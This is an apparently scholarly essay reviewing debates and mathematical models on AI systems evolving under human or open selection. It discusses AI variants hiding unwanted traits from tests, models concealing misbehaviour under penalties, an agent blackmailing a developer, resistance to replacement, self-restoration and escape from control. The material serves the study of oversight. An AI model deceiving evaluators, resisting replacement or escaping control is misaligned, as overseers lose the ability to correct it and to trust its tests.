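Müller and colleagues use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect such systems soon and describe two settings for them. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and nobody sets the criteria. Boudry treats these scenarios as equivalent to his own domesticated and feral AI in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long essay that his commentary condenses.

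Breeder scenarios are already common in AI research. A developer can have a program write many variants of a model's standing instructions, keep the ones that score best on a test, and vary those again. Systems that do more of the work themselves are harder to classify. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Agents that become better at coding also become better at modifying themselves. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people still determine which agents have successors, because people chose the bug fixes and coding problems used as tests.

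Boudry is right about this system by the definition both sides use. But a breeder who sets a test controls only what the test measures, so the agents' other traits can change from one generation to the next without anyone choosing the change.

### What breeders got along with what they wanted

Müller and colleagues think the history of farming gives false reassurance about AI. In Boudry's summary, they argue that breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity and so risk "closing the very gap that enables human control".

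According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the article, thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. Breeders must therefore have changed traits that affect control, not just superficial ones.

The best-known attempt to do this deliberately began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding foxes for tameness alone to see whether this would reproduce the changes that had turned wolves into dogs. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described it in 1999. They began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and the staff later sorted the young foxes by how they reacted. They bred only the tamest, usually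 no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance.

The tamest class of foxes, which whined for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. In a separate line, the researchers bred from the most aggressive foxes and got increasingly aggressive ones.

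The tame line also showed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which Belyaev had not selected for. Many people concluded that tameness brings a set of other changes with it. In 2020 the biologists Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues disputed this. The foxes descended from animals that fur farmers in eastern Canada had already bred for generations, and some of the supposed side effects, such as white patches, were present before the experiment began. The foxes are therefore weak evidence that selection for one trait changes unrelated ones. This criticism does not affect the main result, which is that selecting foxes directly for their response to humans changed that response within a few decades.

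Laying hens are better evidence of unwanted side effects. Breeding for egg production also led to feather loss, cannibalism and more injuries from aggression, and farmers responded by trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. If a breeder counts each hen's eggs separately, a hen that does well by bullying her cage-mates looks like a good one to breed from. The geneticist William Muir instead kept sisters together with their beaks intact and selected families for how well the whole cage survived and laid. Both survival and egg production improved. Muir was still breeding for eggs, but judging hens by the whole cage no longer favoured aggression.

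Some side effects of selection come from neglect. *Grazing Allometry*, a comparison of three cattle breeds, explains that breeders who select strictly for milk or meat unintentionally override traits they pay less attention to. If nobody selects for efficient digestion of fibrous fodder, cattle get worse at it and come to depend on richer feed. Similarly, developers could lose a property they value in a model by never testing for it.

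Human selection can therefore favour traits that humans do not want, but people do not necessarily lose control. Farmers with aggressive hens still decided which hens had chicks, and could breed against aggression once they noticed it. *Mutilating Procedures, Management Practices, and Housing Conditions*, a review of farm animal welfare, describes breeding programmes meant to reduce feather pecking in poultry and tail biting in pigs.

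Breeders can even separate traits that look closely related. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that people bred pit bulls and rottweilers to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their keepers. A developer might similarly build a system that attacks an enemy's computers but still obeys its operator. Dog breeders had an advantage, though, because they could easily tell when a dog had bitten someone.

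In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object to the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. They argue that these species emerged from a wider range of interactions with people. If they are right, the tameness of domestic animals is weaker evidence than Boudry supposes of what control over reproduction achieves.

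### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Whether AI differs from livestock depends on how capability and controllability are related among the models that developers choose between. If more capable models are harder to control, a developer who keeps the highest scorers will unintentionally make the next generation less controllable. If the two traits are unrelated, selecting for capability will not change controllability, and if more capable models follow instructions more reliably, it will improve controllability. In the Price equation, these three cases correspond to a negative, zero and positive covariance between controllability and the number of successors.

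Boudry argues that a wish for self-preservation or dominance does not come with cognitive capacity, and he offers chess programs as evidence. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control. In his view, someone would have to program such a wish, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

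The chess example refutes the claim that skill of any kind brings a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so becoming better at chess gives it no new means of avoiding control. When an agent writes software and operates computers, the skills that help it get around an obstacle in its work would also help it get around a restriction. Müller and colleagues can therefore be right about the ability to escape control even if Boudry is right that this ability does not bring an inclination to use it. Boudry's list of two sources for such an inclination is also incomplete, since models might acquire one from human text during training.

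An organism also does not need much intelligence to do harm. The press release gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate and exploit mammals far more complex than itself. The article therefore treats evolvability as more important than the point at which AI matches human intelligence. However, the example is limited as an argument about breeding, because nobody bred the rabies virus.

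Boudry has some evidence that models are becoming easier to control as they become more capable. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to find better ways to align them, and that models now score better on tests of alignment, meaning how far they behave as people intend. This counts against a simple trade-off between usefulness and control, though how strongly depends on how much those tests can detect.

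### Judging a model by its behaviour

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding AI can go wrong even under human control because evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Developers can read every number in a model's weights, but if they cannot predict its behaviour from those numbers, they have to judge it by how it behaves in tests. Müller and colleagues worry most about rare, catastrophic failures.

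Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one of every million conversations. If developers try 10,000 conversations, the probability that they see no such failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

If a model fails disastrously in one of every million conversations, developers would need about three million test conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the public then holds 100 million conversations with the model, about 100 will end in disaster. These figures assume that test conversations resemble real ones. Developers can improve their odds by testing situations in which failure is likely.

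In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry largely concedes the point. He agrees that people will probably be able to judge advanced AI only by surface features, and that this carries some risk. But he repeats that breeders long worked without understanding inheritance.

Dog breeding is not a very reassuring precedent for rare failures. A dog's relatives differ from it and may not share its hidden fault, but every instance of a model has the same weights and therefore the same fault. Breeders also lived with their dogs for years before deciding which to breed from, while a company may put a model into millions of homes after a few weeks of tests.

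### What an imperfect test leaves behind

A test can miss rare failures by chance, but it can also miss a trait because the models that have it behave well under test conditions. Suppose developers have 1,000 variants of a model, and 100 of them have an unwanted trait. Eighty of these are open, meaning that they show the trait about as often in tests as elsewhere, and the other 20 hide it during tests. The developers run a test that detects 95 per cent of the open variants and 10 per cent of the hiding ones, discard the variants it detects, and repeat the test on the rest.

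| | Before testing | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants without the trait | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Open variants with the trait | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Hiding variants with the trait | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Share of all variants with the trait | 10% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Share of these that hide it | 20% | 82% | 99% |

The first test reduces the share of variants with the trait by about three quarters. But most of the variants that still have it are of the kind the test is bad at finding, so further rounds achieve much less. From the second test to the third, the number of variants that developers detect falls by about two thirds, from 5.6 to 1.8, while the number that have the trait before each test falls by only a quarter, from 22 to 16.4. Better results on a fixed test can therefore exaggerate the improvement in the models, which is a reason for caution about Rinehart's evidence.

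The example assumes, above all, that developers copy the survivors with their traits intact, so the successors of a hiding variant also hide. If developers train the next generation from scratch on different data, the trait may disappear or return unhidden. The example also assumes that hiding variants exist at the start, that the test never rejects a good variant, and that nobody improves the test. Real companies choose among far fewer than 1,000 models, so chance would matter more.

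It also assumes that developers discard the variants that fail. In practice, developers may retrain those variants, which could be better or worse. Suppose retraining removes the trait from 68 of the 76 open variants that the first test detects and teaches the other 8 to hide it. There would then be 26 variants that hide the trait, more than at the start.

Testing alone does not make the hiding variants more common in the whole population. Their share falls slightly in the first round, from 2 per cent to 1.95, and goes on falling. To spread, they need some other advantage. If the test detects a fraction *t* of them, and those that pass leave 1 + *s* times as many copies as an ordinary variant, their share grows when

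$$(1-t)(1+s) > 1$$

For the hiding variants, *t* is 0.1, so the trait must bring at least about 11 per cent more copies to spread. The open variants would need more than 20 times as many copies as ordinary ones. A trait that users or companies reward might well exceed the 11 per cent threshold. Flattery is a good candidate, because people may enjoy it without recognising it. Resistance to shutdown is a worse one, because buyers would usually dislike it. If developers improved the test until it detected half of the hiding variants, the trait would have to double the number of copies to spread.

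Farmers spray insects and doctors give antibiotics to reduce pests and infections, but the insects and bacteria that survive are disproportionately those that can withstand the treatment. Müller and colleagues generalise from this that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to evade the control. Boudry agrees that this selection would make feral AI hard to eradicate.

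With pests, people choose only which ones to kill. The resistant survivors then reproduce on their own in enormous numbers, and new mutations keep arising. AI developers, by contrast, choose which models to build each new generation from, so they could stop using a lineage that had passed their test if somebody had reason to distrust it.

### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

The screening example supports Boudry and Friederich's objection that a system must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, because the test creates none of the 100 unwanted variants and only changes which of them remain.

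Selection can explain why a trait is common even if it did not create the trait, just as antibiotics explain why resistant bacteria have become common. Müller and colleagues also allow that deception may emerge from training instead of evolving. If so, their argument isn't circular, because training produces the trait and selection preserves it. But their explanation then depends largely on training, and someone who fears selfish AI has to show that training produces selfishness.

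The hidden trait need not be selfishness, and a model can hide it without planning to. A model might cut corners on long tasks but do short ones properly because its training rewarded careful work on short tasks. If the developers' test contains only short tasks, the model will pass. Self-copying programs in one well-known experiment likewise came to behave differently under test, although they were too simple to have intentions. The circularity objection does not apply to hidden faults of this kind, but these faults also do not support the claim that AI systems will acquire a survival drive.

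Boudry's further objection concerns the word "deception". In biology, he argues, deception benefits somebody. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know it is deceiving a predator, but its genes spread because the predator is fooled. Boudry holds that once a language model is in use, nothing about its future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone. A model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive, just as it will produce declarations of love in a romance. He calls this the appearance of deception.

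This argument is persuasive about a single conversation, since an instance that misleads a user does not leave more copies of its weights by doing so. It is less persuasive about versions of a model. If a company releases whichever candidate passes its safety tests, and one candidate passes because its behaviour under test misleads the testers, then its future copies depend on the deception. The selection is the same whether the model has an interest in the result or merely reproduces a pattern from its training text. That difference matters for deciding whether the model has a survival drive, and Boudry's caution on that question is reasonable.

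He also says that a Darwinian account of deception would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness to be heritable and lead to more copies of the systems that have it. He thinks the opposite happens, because companies retrain models that are caught deceiving and select against the behaviour in later releases. His requirements are the right ones for deception to spread through a whole population, but his evidence concerns deception that companies noticed, which corresponds to the 80 open variants in the example.

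Müller and colleagues have little evidence that deception helps AI models spread. Boudry complains that their article gave no reference for its claim that models can already deceive. They reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. They cite a magazine article about an AI agent that blackmailed a software developer, but a single incident cannot show that deceptive models leave more successors than honest ones.

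### Many breeders with different aims

The arithmetic so far covers only one developer and one test, but many companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and alter. Müller and colleagues argue that this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform that adapts the model may select for holding users' attention or evading content filters, and criminals may select for skill in attacking computers. Later selection could undo the effects of earlier selection.

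Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, even without a central programme. Neither the people who produced medieval crops nor Darwin's pointer owners had one. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so they are less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish and domineering AI. The traits that criminals breed serve human purposes. He compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive because they wanted profits.

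Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but concedes with the cigarette example that deliberate selection by some people can produce what others do not want. A system that evades filters is dangerous regardless of who bred it. Variety among breeders is only a partial protection. It prevents convergence on traits that suit one purpose and not another, but breeders with very different aims could find some of the same traits useful, such as getting past an obstacle without asking permission. Breeders also apply different tests, so a model that fails the strictest test can still spread through breeders who are less strict.

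### Pandemics and precaution

The two sides agree that blind selection of AI systems would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for an immensely long time, while people have always controlled AI systems.

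Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They accept that the virus evolved in an ecosystem scenario and that AI may be only at the first steps. They meant that experts knew every conceivable route to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. On this reading, the comparison offers no evidence that dangerous AI evolution is close. For that, the reply relies instead on tests in which models copied themselves, which concern escape from breeders rather than the results of breeding.

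Boudry doubts even the restated version. He says that many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and that nobody could have predicted the mutations that made the coronavirus so successful. He expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict. That weakens the claim that every route was known, but not the case for regulation. If nobody can foresee which self-copying system will cause trouble, a general restriction on self-copying makes more sense than a list of dangerous designs.

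Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, as stated in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes considerably further than the declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures.

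Boudry replies that precaution can also cause deaths. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. These cases count against a rule that considers only the harms of a new technology. They count less against restrictions with few downsides, and Boudry accepts a version of the precautionary principle reserved for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The practical disagreement is about AI that people still breed. Müller and colleagues want complete central human control over its reproduction, while Boudry thinks current breeding is mostly working.

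Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS, complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without measurements. They propose that regulators check five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can start new instances or copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later systems;
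- whether something alters them, such as retraining or self-modification;
- whether rewards, market success or the evasion of controls affect which variants continue;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent, covering changes to instructions, memory and weights, and to forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers could use these records to test the main assumption of the screening example, because the records would show which later systems inherited something from a model that had passed. The records would not reveal a hidden trait, but if one were discovered, developers could trace the other systems likely to have it. Rana and Singh observe that deception matters more when deceptive variants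 can persist, recombine and undergo selection across deployments. They propose no numerical limits for heredity or the strength of selection, and nobody in the exchange estimates either for AI systems now in use.

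## Mathematical models of selection among AI lineages

Hendrycks argued mostly in words and examples that selfish AI would spread. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 Marginal Revolution post about Hendrycks's paper. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent had not built one.

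Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple ideas. The first is that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. The second is that people can offer AI systems something like an employment contract, with terms that make good work worthwhile. He conceded that a risk-averse system might shirk under such a contract, but people would stop investing in one that shirked completely, so selection would still act against it.

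### Copying and retraining in one equation

The Price equation, which separates the effect of selection on a trait from that of changes between parent and successor, is enough to test some of these claims with numbers. Suppose three equally common lineages score 1, 2 and 3 for resisting replacement, where a higher score means owners find it harder to switch to another model. Let *z* be a lineage's score and *w* the number of copies deployers make of it. The covariance of *w* and *z* is the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*.

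If deployers make 1, 2 and 3 copies of the lineages that score 1, 2 and 3, the average of *wz* is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or 4.67, and the product of the averages is 4. The covariance is therefore 0.67. Dividing by the average of 2 copies gives 0.33, so the mean score rises from 2 to 2.33. If deployers make 3, 2 and 1 copies, the covariance is −0.67 and the mean falls to 1.67. Both cases assume that descendants score the same as their parents. If developers also retrain every descendant so that it scores 0.5 lower, the mean in the first case falls from 2 to 1.83, even though deployers still make the most copies of the most resistant lineage.

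These results are the same whether a company, millions of customers or a self-copying program makes the copies. They depend on how the trait covaries with being copied and on what developers change between generations. Cowen's remark about pleasing AI systems is a claim about this covariance, which is negative if resisting replacement annoys the people who choose models and positive if it keeps customers from leaving.

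The equation also applies to reproductive success itself. If *z* is replaced by *w*, and descendants have the same *w* as their parents, it becomes

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

where a bar denotes an average and Var is the variance, which is never negative. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In the example, mean success rises from 2 to 2.33, then to 2.57, and approaches 3 as the most copied lineage takes over. The theorem holds only if nothing changes between parent and offspring. With frequent mutation, mean fitness can fall, and the fittest type may not even win. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with two peaks of fitness, one tall and narrow, the other lower and broad. Offspring of organisms on the narrow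 peak mostly land beside it, where they do badly, so organisms on the broad peak can have more descendants in the long run. Experiments on the evolution of viruses have confirmed the effect.

Developers change far more between two versions of a model than mutation changes between a parent and its offspring. Predicting more than one generation of AI evolution therefore requires assumptions about where those changes come from.

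### What each model counts

Three papers from 2026 supply such assumptions. In one, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the other two. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines when selection favours AI behaviour that benefits people, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares selection with learning and deliberate search. The papers differ in what they count as an individual and in what they leave to people.

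| Model | Individual | Fitness | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | A program that designs successors | Computing power for its descendants | How much computing power to give, but not what the program designs |
| Lo and Zhao on coexistence | A fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model | Number of such units in the next cycle of training and deployment | Which units to restore after a failure, reward or penalise |
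| Lo and Zhao on adaptation | An agent with an inherited probability of choosing one of two actions | Number of offspring, which depends on whether the action suits the environment | The target by which an evaluator judges improvements |

In the coexistence paper, a large AI model counts as several individuals because it uses more computing power. By this count, a lineage can grow when its developers make the AI model larger, even if no one starts another copy.

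### When AI systems design their successors

Harris assumes that people cannot control which successors an AI program designs. But people do control the computers, so they can decide which designs run. He expects AI design to move in one direction, unlike mutations in DNA, which are roughly reversible. He therefore arranges all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which a lineage never returns to an earlier program.

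Fitness does not necessarily rise in such a tree. If every program has only one possible successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, mean fitness will keep falling forever because there are no alternatives for selection to act on.

Even when there are alternatives, the fittest program today may not have the most descendants later. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of each, after ten generations A's lineage has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 512. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent

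$$g = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

where *Z*(*s*) is the size of a lineage after *s* generations. It is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation, and equals 1 for A and 2 for B. The limit does not exist for every lineage, but where it does, lineages whose exponent is below that of the whole population eventually shrink to a negligible share.

One of his examples shows how an early design choice can determine a lineage's fate. Fitness starts at 1, and each program has one fitter and one less fit successor. The steps up or down halve each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so fitness can approach 2. A step up followed by a step down produces a program with a fitness of 1.25, above the starting value. But none of its descendants can reach 1.5, and other lineages will crowd them out.

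Harris shows that mean fitness is guaranteed to reach the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies prevent later design mistakes from undoing the fitness the population has already reached. A weaker condition is that every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor that is no less fit. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least η times the maximum, and the population may still fluctuate.

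Developers could easily keep copies of old weights, but locking also requires people to continue giving those copies the same computing power in every later generation. Evaluators who learned to recognise an old model's tricks would stop giving it the same computing power.

Harris's main result for AI safety concerns deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Then, under locking and with an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both. If capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 2, mean fitness approaches 5, which requires both contributions to approach their maximum.

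This result depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If people detect deceptive systems and give them less computing power, honest systems are fitter, and the same model predicts that honesty will spread. The model also omits any trade-off between the traits, such as when a system spends effort on deceiving evaluators instead of on useful work. It formalises Müller and colleagues' worry about judging AI by its behaviour, but provides no independent reason to think that deceptive systems are copied more.

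The fittest programs may also not be the most beneficial to people. Harris shows that the expected benefit approaches the average benefit of programs at the highest fitness, provided that this average changes smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. Programs of moderate fitness might benefit people more if the fittest programs succeeded partly by exploiting the evaluation. Where a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the danger can remain even as bad programs become a smaller share of the population.

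### Why copies of one model fail together

In Harris's model every program has a fixed fitness, so no accident can wipe out a successful lineage. But real instances with the same weights share the same faults. They often also share data, hardware and an owner, who may withdraw them all on the same day. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. A fault in anything those agents shared could have affected all of them.

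This changes how many individuals a lineage really contains. Suppose *N* instances face the same risks, and the correlation between the fates of any two is *ρ*. For the purpose of spreading risk, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent instances. A million instances with a correlation of only 0.01 spread risk about as well as 100 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they spread it no better than a single instance, though they still do a million instances' work.

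Shared failures strongly affect selection because growth multiplies across generations. A lineage that doubles for 30 generations and then loses every member has no descendants. Lo and Zhao use this to explain how selection could favour AI that helps people, even if helping slows its reproduction.

In one model, an instance can take a self-directed action, using all its resources to finance more instances, or an aligned action, giving up a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. Each lineage passes on a probability *f* of aligned action. In each cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability *p* of a shock that stops all of a lineage's instances at once. The lineage then depends on someone restoring them, and people prefer to restore instances that have helped them.

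In this example, the chance of a shock is 5 per cent, and helping reduces an instance's growth factor by 10 per cent. In a normal cycle, self-directed instances double, and aligned ones grow by a factor of 1.8. After a shock, people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones.

| Lineage | Normal cycle | Shock | Arithmetic average | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully self-directed | ×2.0 | ×0 | 1.90 | Extinct at the first shock |
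| Half aligned | ×1.9 | ×0.5 | 1.83 | ×1.78 |
| Fully aligned | ×1.8 | ×1.0 | 1.76 | ×1.75 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest expected number of offspring per cycle and is the first to disappear. The mixed lineage does best over many cycles. In this example the long-run growth rate is

$$p \ln f + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-cf)\big)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives *f* = *p*/*c*, or one half. Helping people works like an insurance premium, which costs a little in every normal cycle and pays out after a shock. The lineage survives because people think it worth restoring. Its instances do not have to resist shutdown or value their own survival.

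This result assumes that instances with the same weights decide independently, so that some help people while others do not. Instances may decide independently if they have different users and tasks. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite case, where all instances of a lineage act alike in each cycle. A lineage then cannot mix the two behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

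When a lineage depends wholly on people, it needs their help about as much whether its instances act alike or independently. With the numbers above, acting alike even raises the favoured share from one half to one. But when instances act alike, alignment disappears sooner as lineages learn to restore themselves. Selection favours some alignment until a lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches 53 per cent of what people provide if instances are independent, but only 16 per cent if they all act alike.

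### What weakens the incentive to help

People will sometimes restore the wrong instances. Let *s* be the probability that they restore an aligned instance and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let *h* be a lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, as a fraction of the human capacity. The aligned share that selection favours is then

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h}{2s-1}$$

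with negative values counting as 0 and values above 1 counting as 1. The first term is the value of insurance. Each of the others reduces it, because self-directed instances can get protection without paying for it, either through people's mistakes or through their own efforts. With the same 5 per cent risk and 10 per cent cost as before, the formula gives the following shares:

| Accuracy of people's choices (*s*) | Self-restoration (*h*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
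|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0 |

People who are right 70 per cent of the time create no incentive for AI lineages to help them, even though they do much better than chance. If people choose at random, any benefit from helping them goes equally to all lineages, including those that did not help.

The picture changes if people also reward helpful instances in normal times. Suppose the reward is a fraction *B* of a normal cycle's yield. Selection then favours full alignment whenever

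$$(2s-1)B \geq c$$

which resembles Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, with accurate choice in the place of relatedness. At 80 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of 17 per cent is enough. Cowen's first idea therefore has a place in the model, and it makes a large difference. Most of Lo and Zhao's bleaker results set *B* to zero, so that people help AI systems only after failures. Companies already finance the models that customers like in normal times, which makes this a poor description of the present market. But customers usually pay for what benefits them, while alignment in this model means benefiting the human population. A reward from the market may therefore go to the wrong behaviour.

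An AI lineage's dependence on people can weaken over time. If the lineage can put resources into restoring itself, it will do so once this gives more protection per unit of resources than helping people does. The aligned share favoured by selection then falls abruptly to zero. This can happen without new technology if people's capacity for restoration is fixed and the AI population keeps growing, because each instance then gets less human help.

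People may also stop choosing carefully. Telling aligned systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and those who make no effort may enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as heritable types and show that the careful ones die out if everyone shares the benefits equally. This is one of the least convincing parts of the paper, because governments and companies can pay specialists to evaluate AI systems without waiting for carefulness to spread through inheritance. Such evaluation is still a public good, however, so paying for it remains a problem.

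### When some alignment is too little

Even if selection favours some help for people, it may not favour enough to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If these effects can grow without limit and each unit of aligned activity does twice as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, at least a third of activity must be aligned for the population to keep growing. In the table above, 95 per cent accuracy would produce enough aligned activity, but 80 per cent would not.

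In the model, a shortfall leads to human extinction only if the AI population can outgrow the human one without human help. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, AI does less damage, and human numbers do not fall to zero. If AI lineages can restore themselves, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and parameters, varying only the timing of shocks. In these simulations, human capacity for restoration rose with human numbers. The aligned share reached the necessary level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs.

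These outcomes depend heavily on the assumption that AI activity that does not serve people harms them. An AI system that ran a business for its own benefit might have no effect on human numbers, or might increase them. If self-directed activity were harmless, human survival in the model would not require alignment.

### Penalties that work and penalties that backfire

People can also select against self-directed AI directly, by limiting its copies. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI under such a penalty: compliant systems that help people, openly self-directed systems, systems that only appear to help, and systems that escape control and reproduce elsewhere. In one example, they assume that helping people reduces a system's reproduction by 10 per cent, only appearing to help by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. They also assume that inspectors misjudge one in ten compliant systems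 and one in ten openly self-directed systems.

Compliant systems win when the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. A 10 per cent penalty is too weak, and the self-directed systems win. At 90 per cent, the systems that only appear to help do best, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, and each mistake removes more copies when the penalty is severe.

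The upper limit depends on inspection. It is

$$\pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E) - c}{\varepsilon(1-c)}$$

where *c*, *c*<sub>D</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub> are the costs of compliance, false appearances and escape, and ε is the error rate. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent raises the limit above 100 per cent, so no penalty would then be too severe. Making false appearances and escape more expensive has a similar effect. If either costs less than real help, however, no penalty makes compliance the most successful strategy.

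Some evidence suggests that penalties can lead models to conceal misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This supports the direction of the effect, but does not show how much concealment disadvantages a model or whether concealing models would leave more successors.

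People must also keep the ability to impose penalties. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that remaining independent of AI reduces people's reproduction by 30 per cent but protects them when AI fails. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each human generation, selection favours independence in a third of people; at 5 per cent, the share falls to a sixth. More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people able to control it. Lo and Zhao again treat a social choice as an inherited one, but the incentive to stop maintaining a demanding skill does not depend on inheritance.

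Suppose control succeeds and then ends. If people no longer distinguish between helpful and self-directed systems, and helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value over 50 generations. If people still favour helpful systems to some degree, the change can be much slower. In simulations of three such cases, the median time for the population to approach its long-run behaviour ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least three centuries.

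### Learning, search and the wrong target

Selection is slow in those simulations because no lineage changes its behaviour, so the population changes only as some lineages replace others. Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation examines what happens if AI systems can also learn or search for improvements and pass them on.

They imagine an environment that is in one of two states in each generation. One action succeeds in each state, and agents that choose the wrong action leave no offspring. All members of a lineage face the same state, so a lineage that always chose one action would soon die out. It does best by matching probabilities. If a state occurs 60 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the lineage should choose the action that suits it. A lineage in which a fraction *f* chooses that action, when the right fraction is *p*, loses

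$$R = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

in expected logarithmic growth per generation. If the right fraction changes from 40 to 60 per cent and the lineage does not adjust, its loss is 0.081, which corresponds to growing about 8 per cent more slowly.

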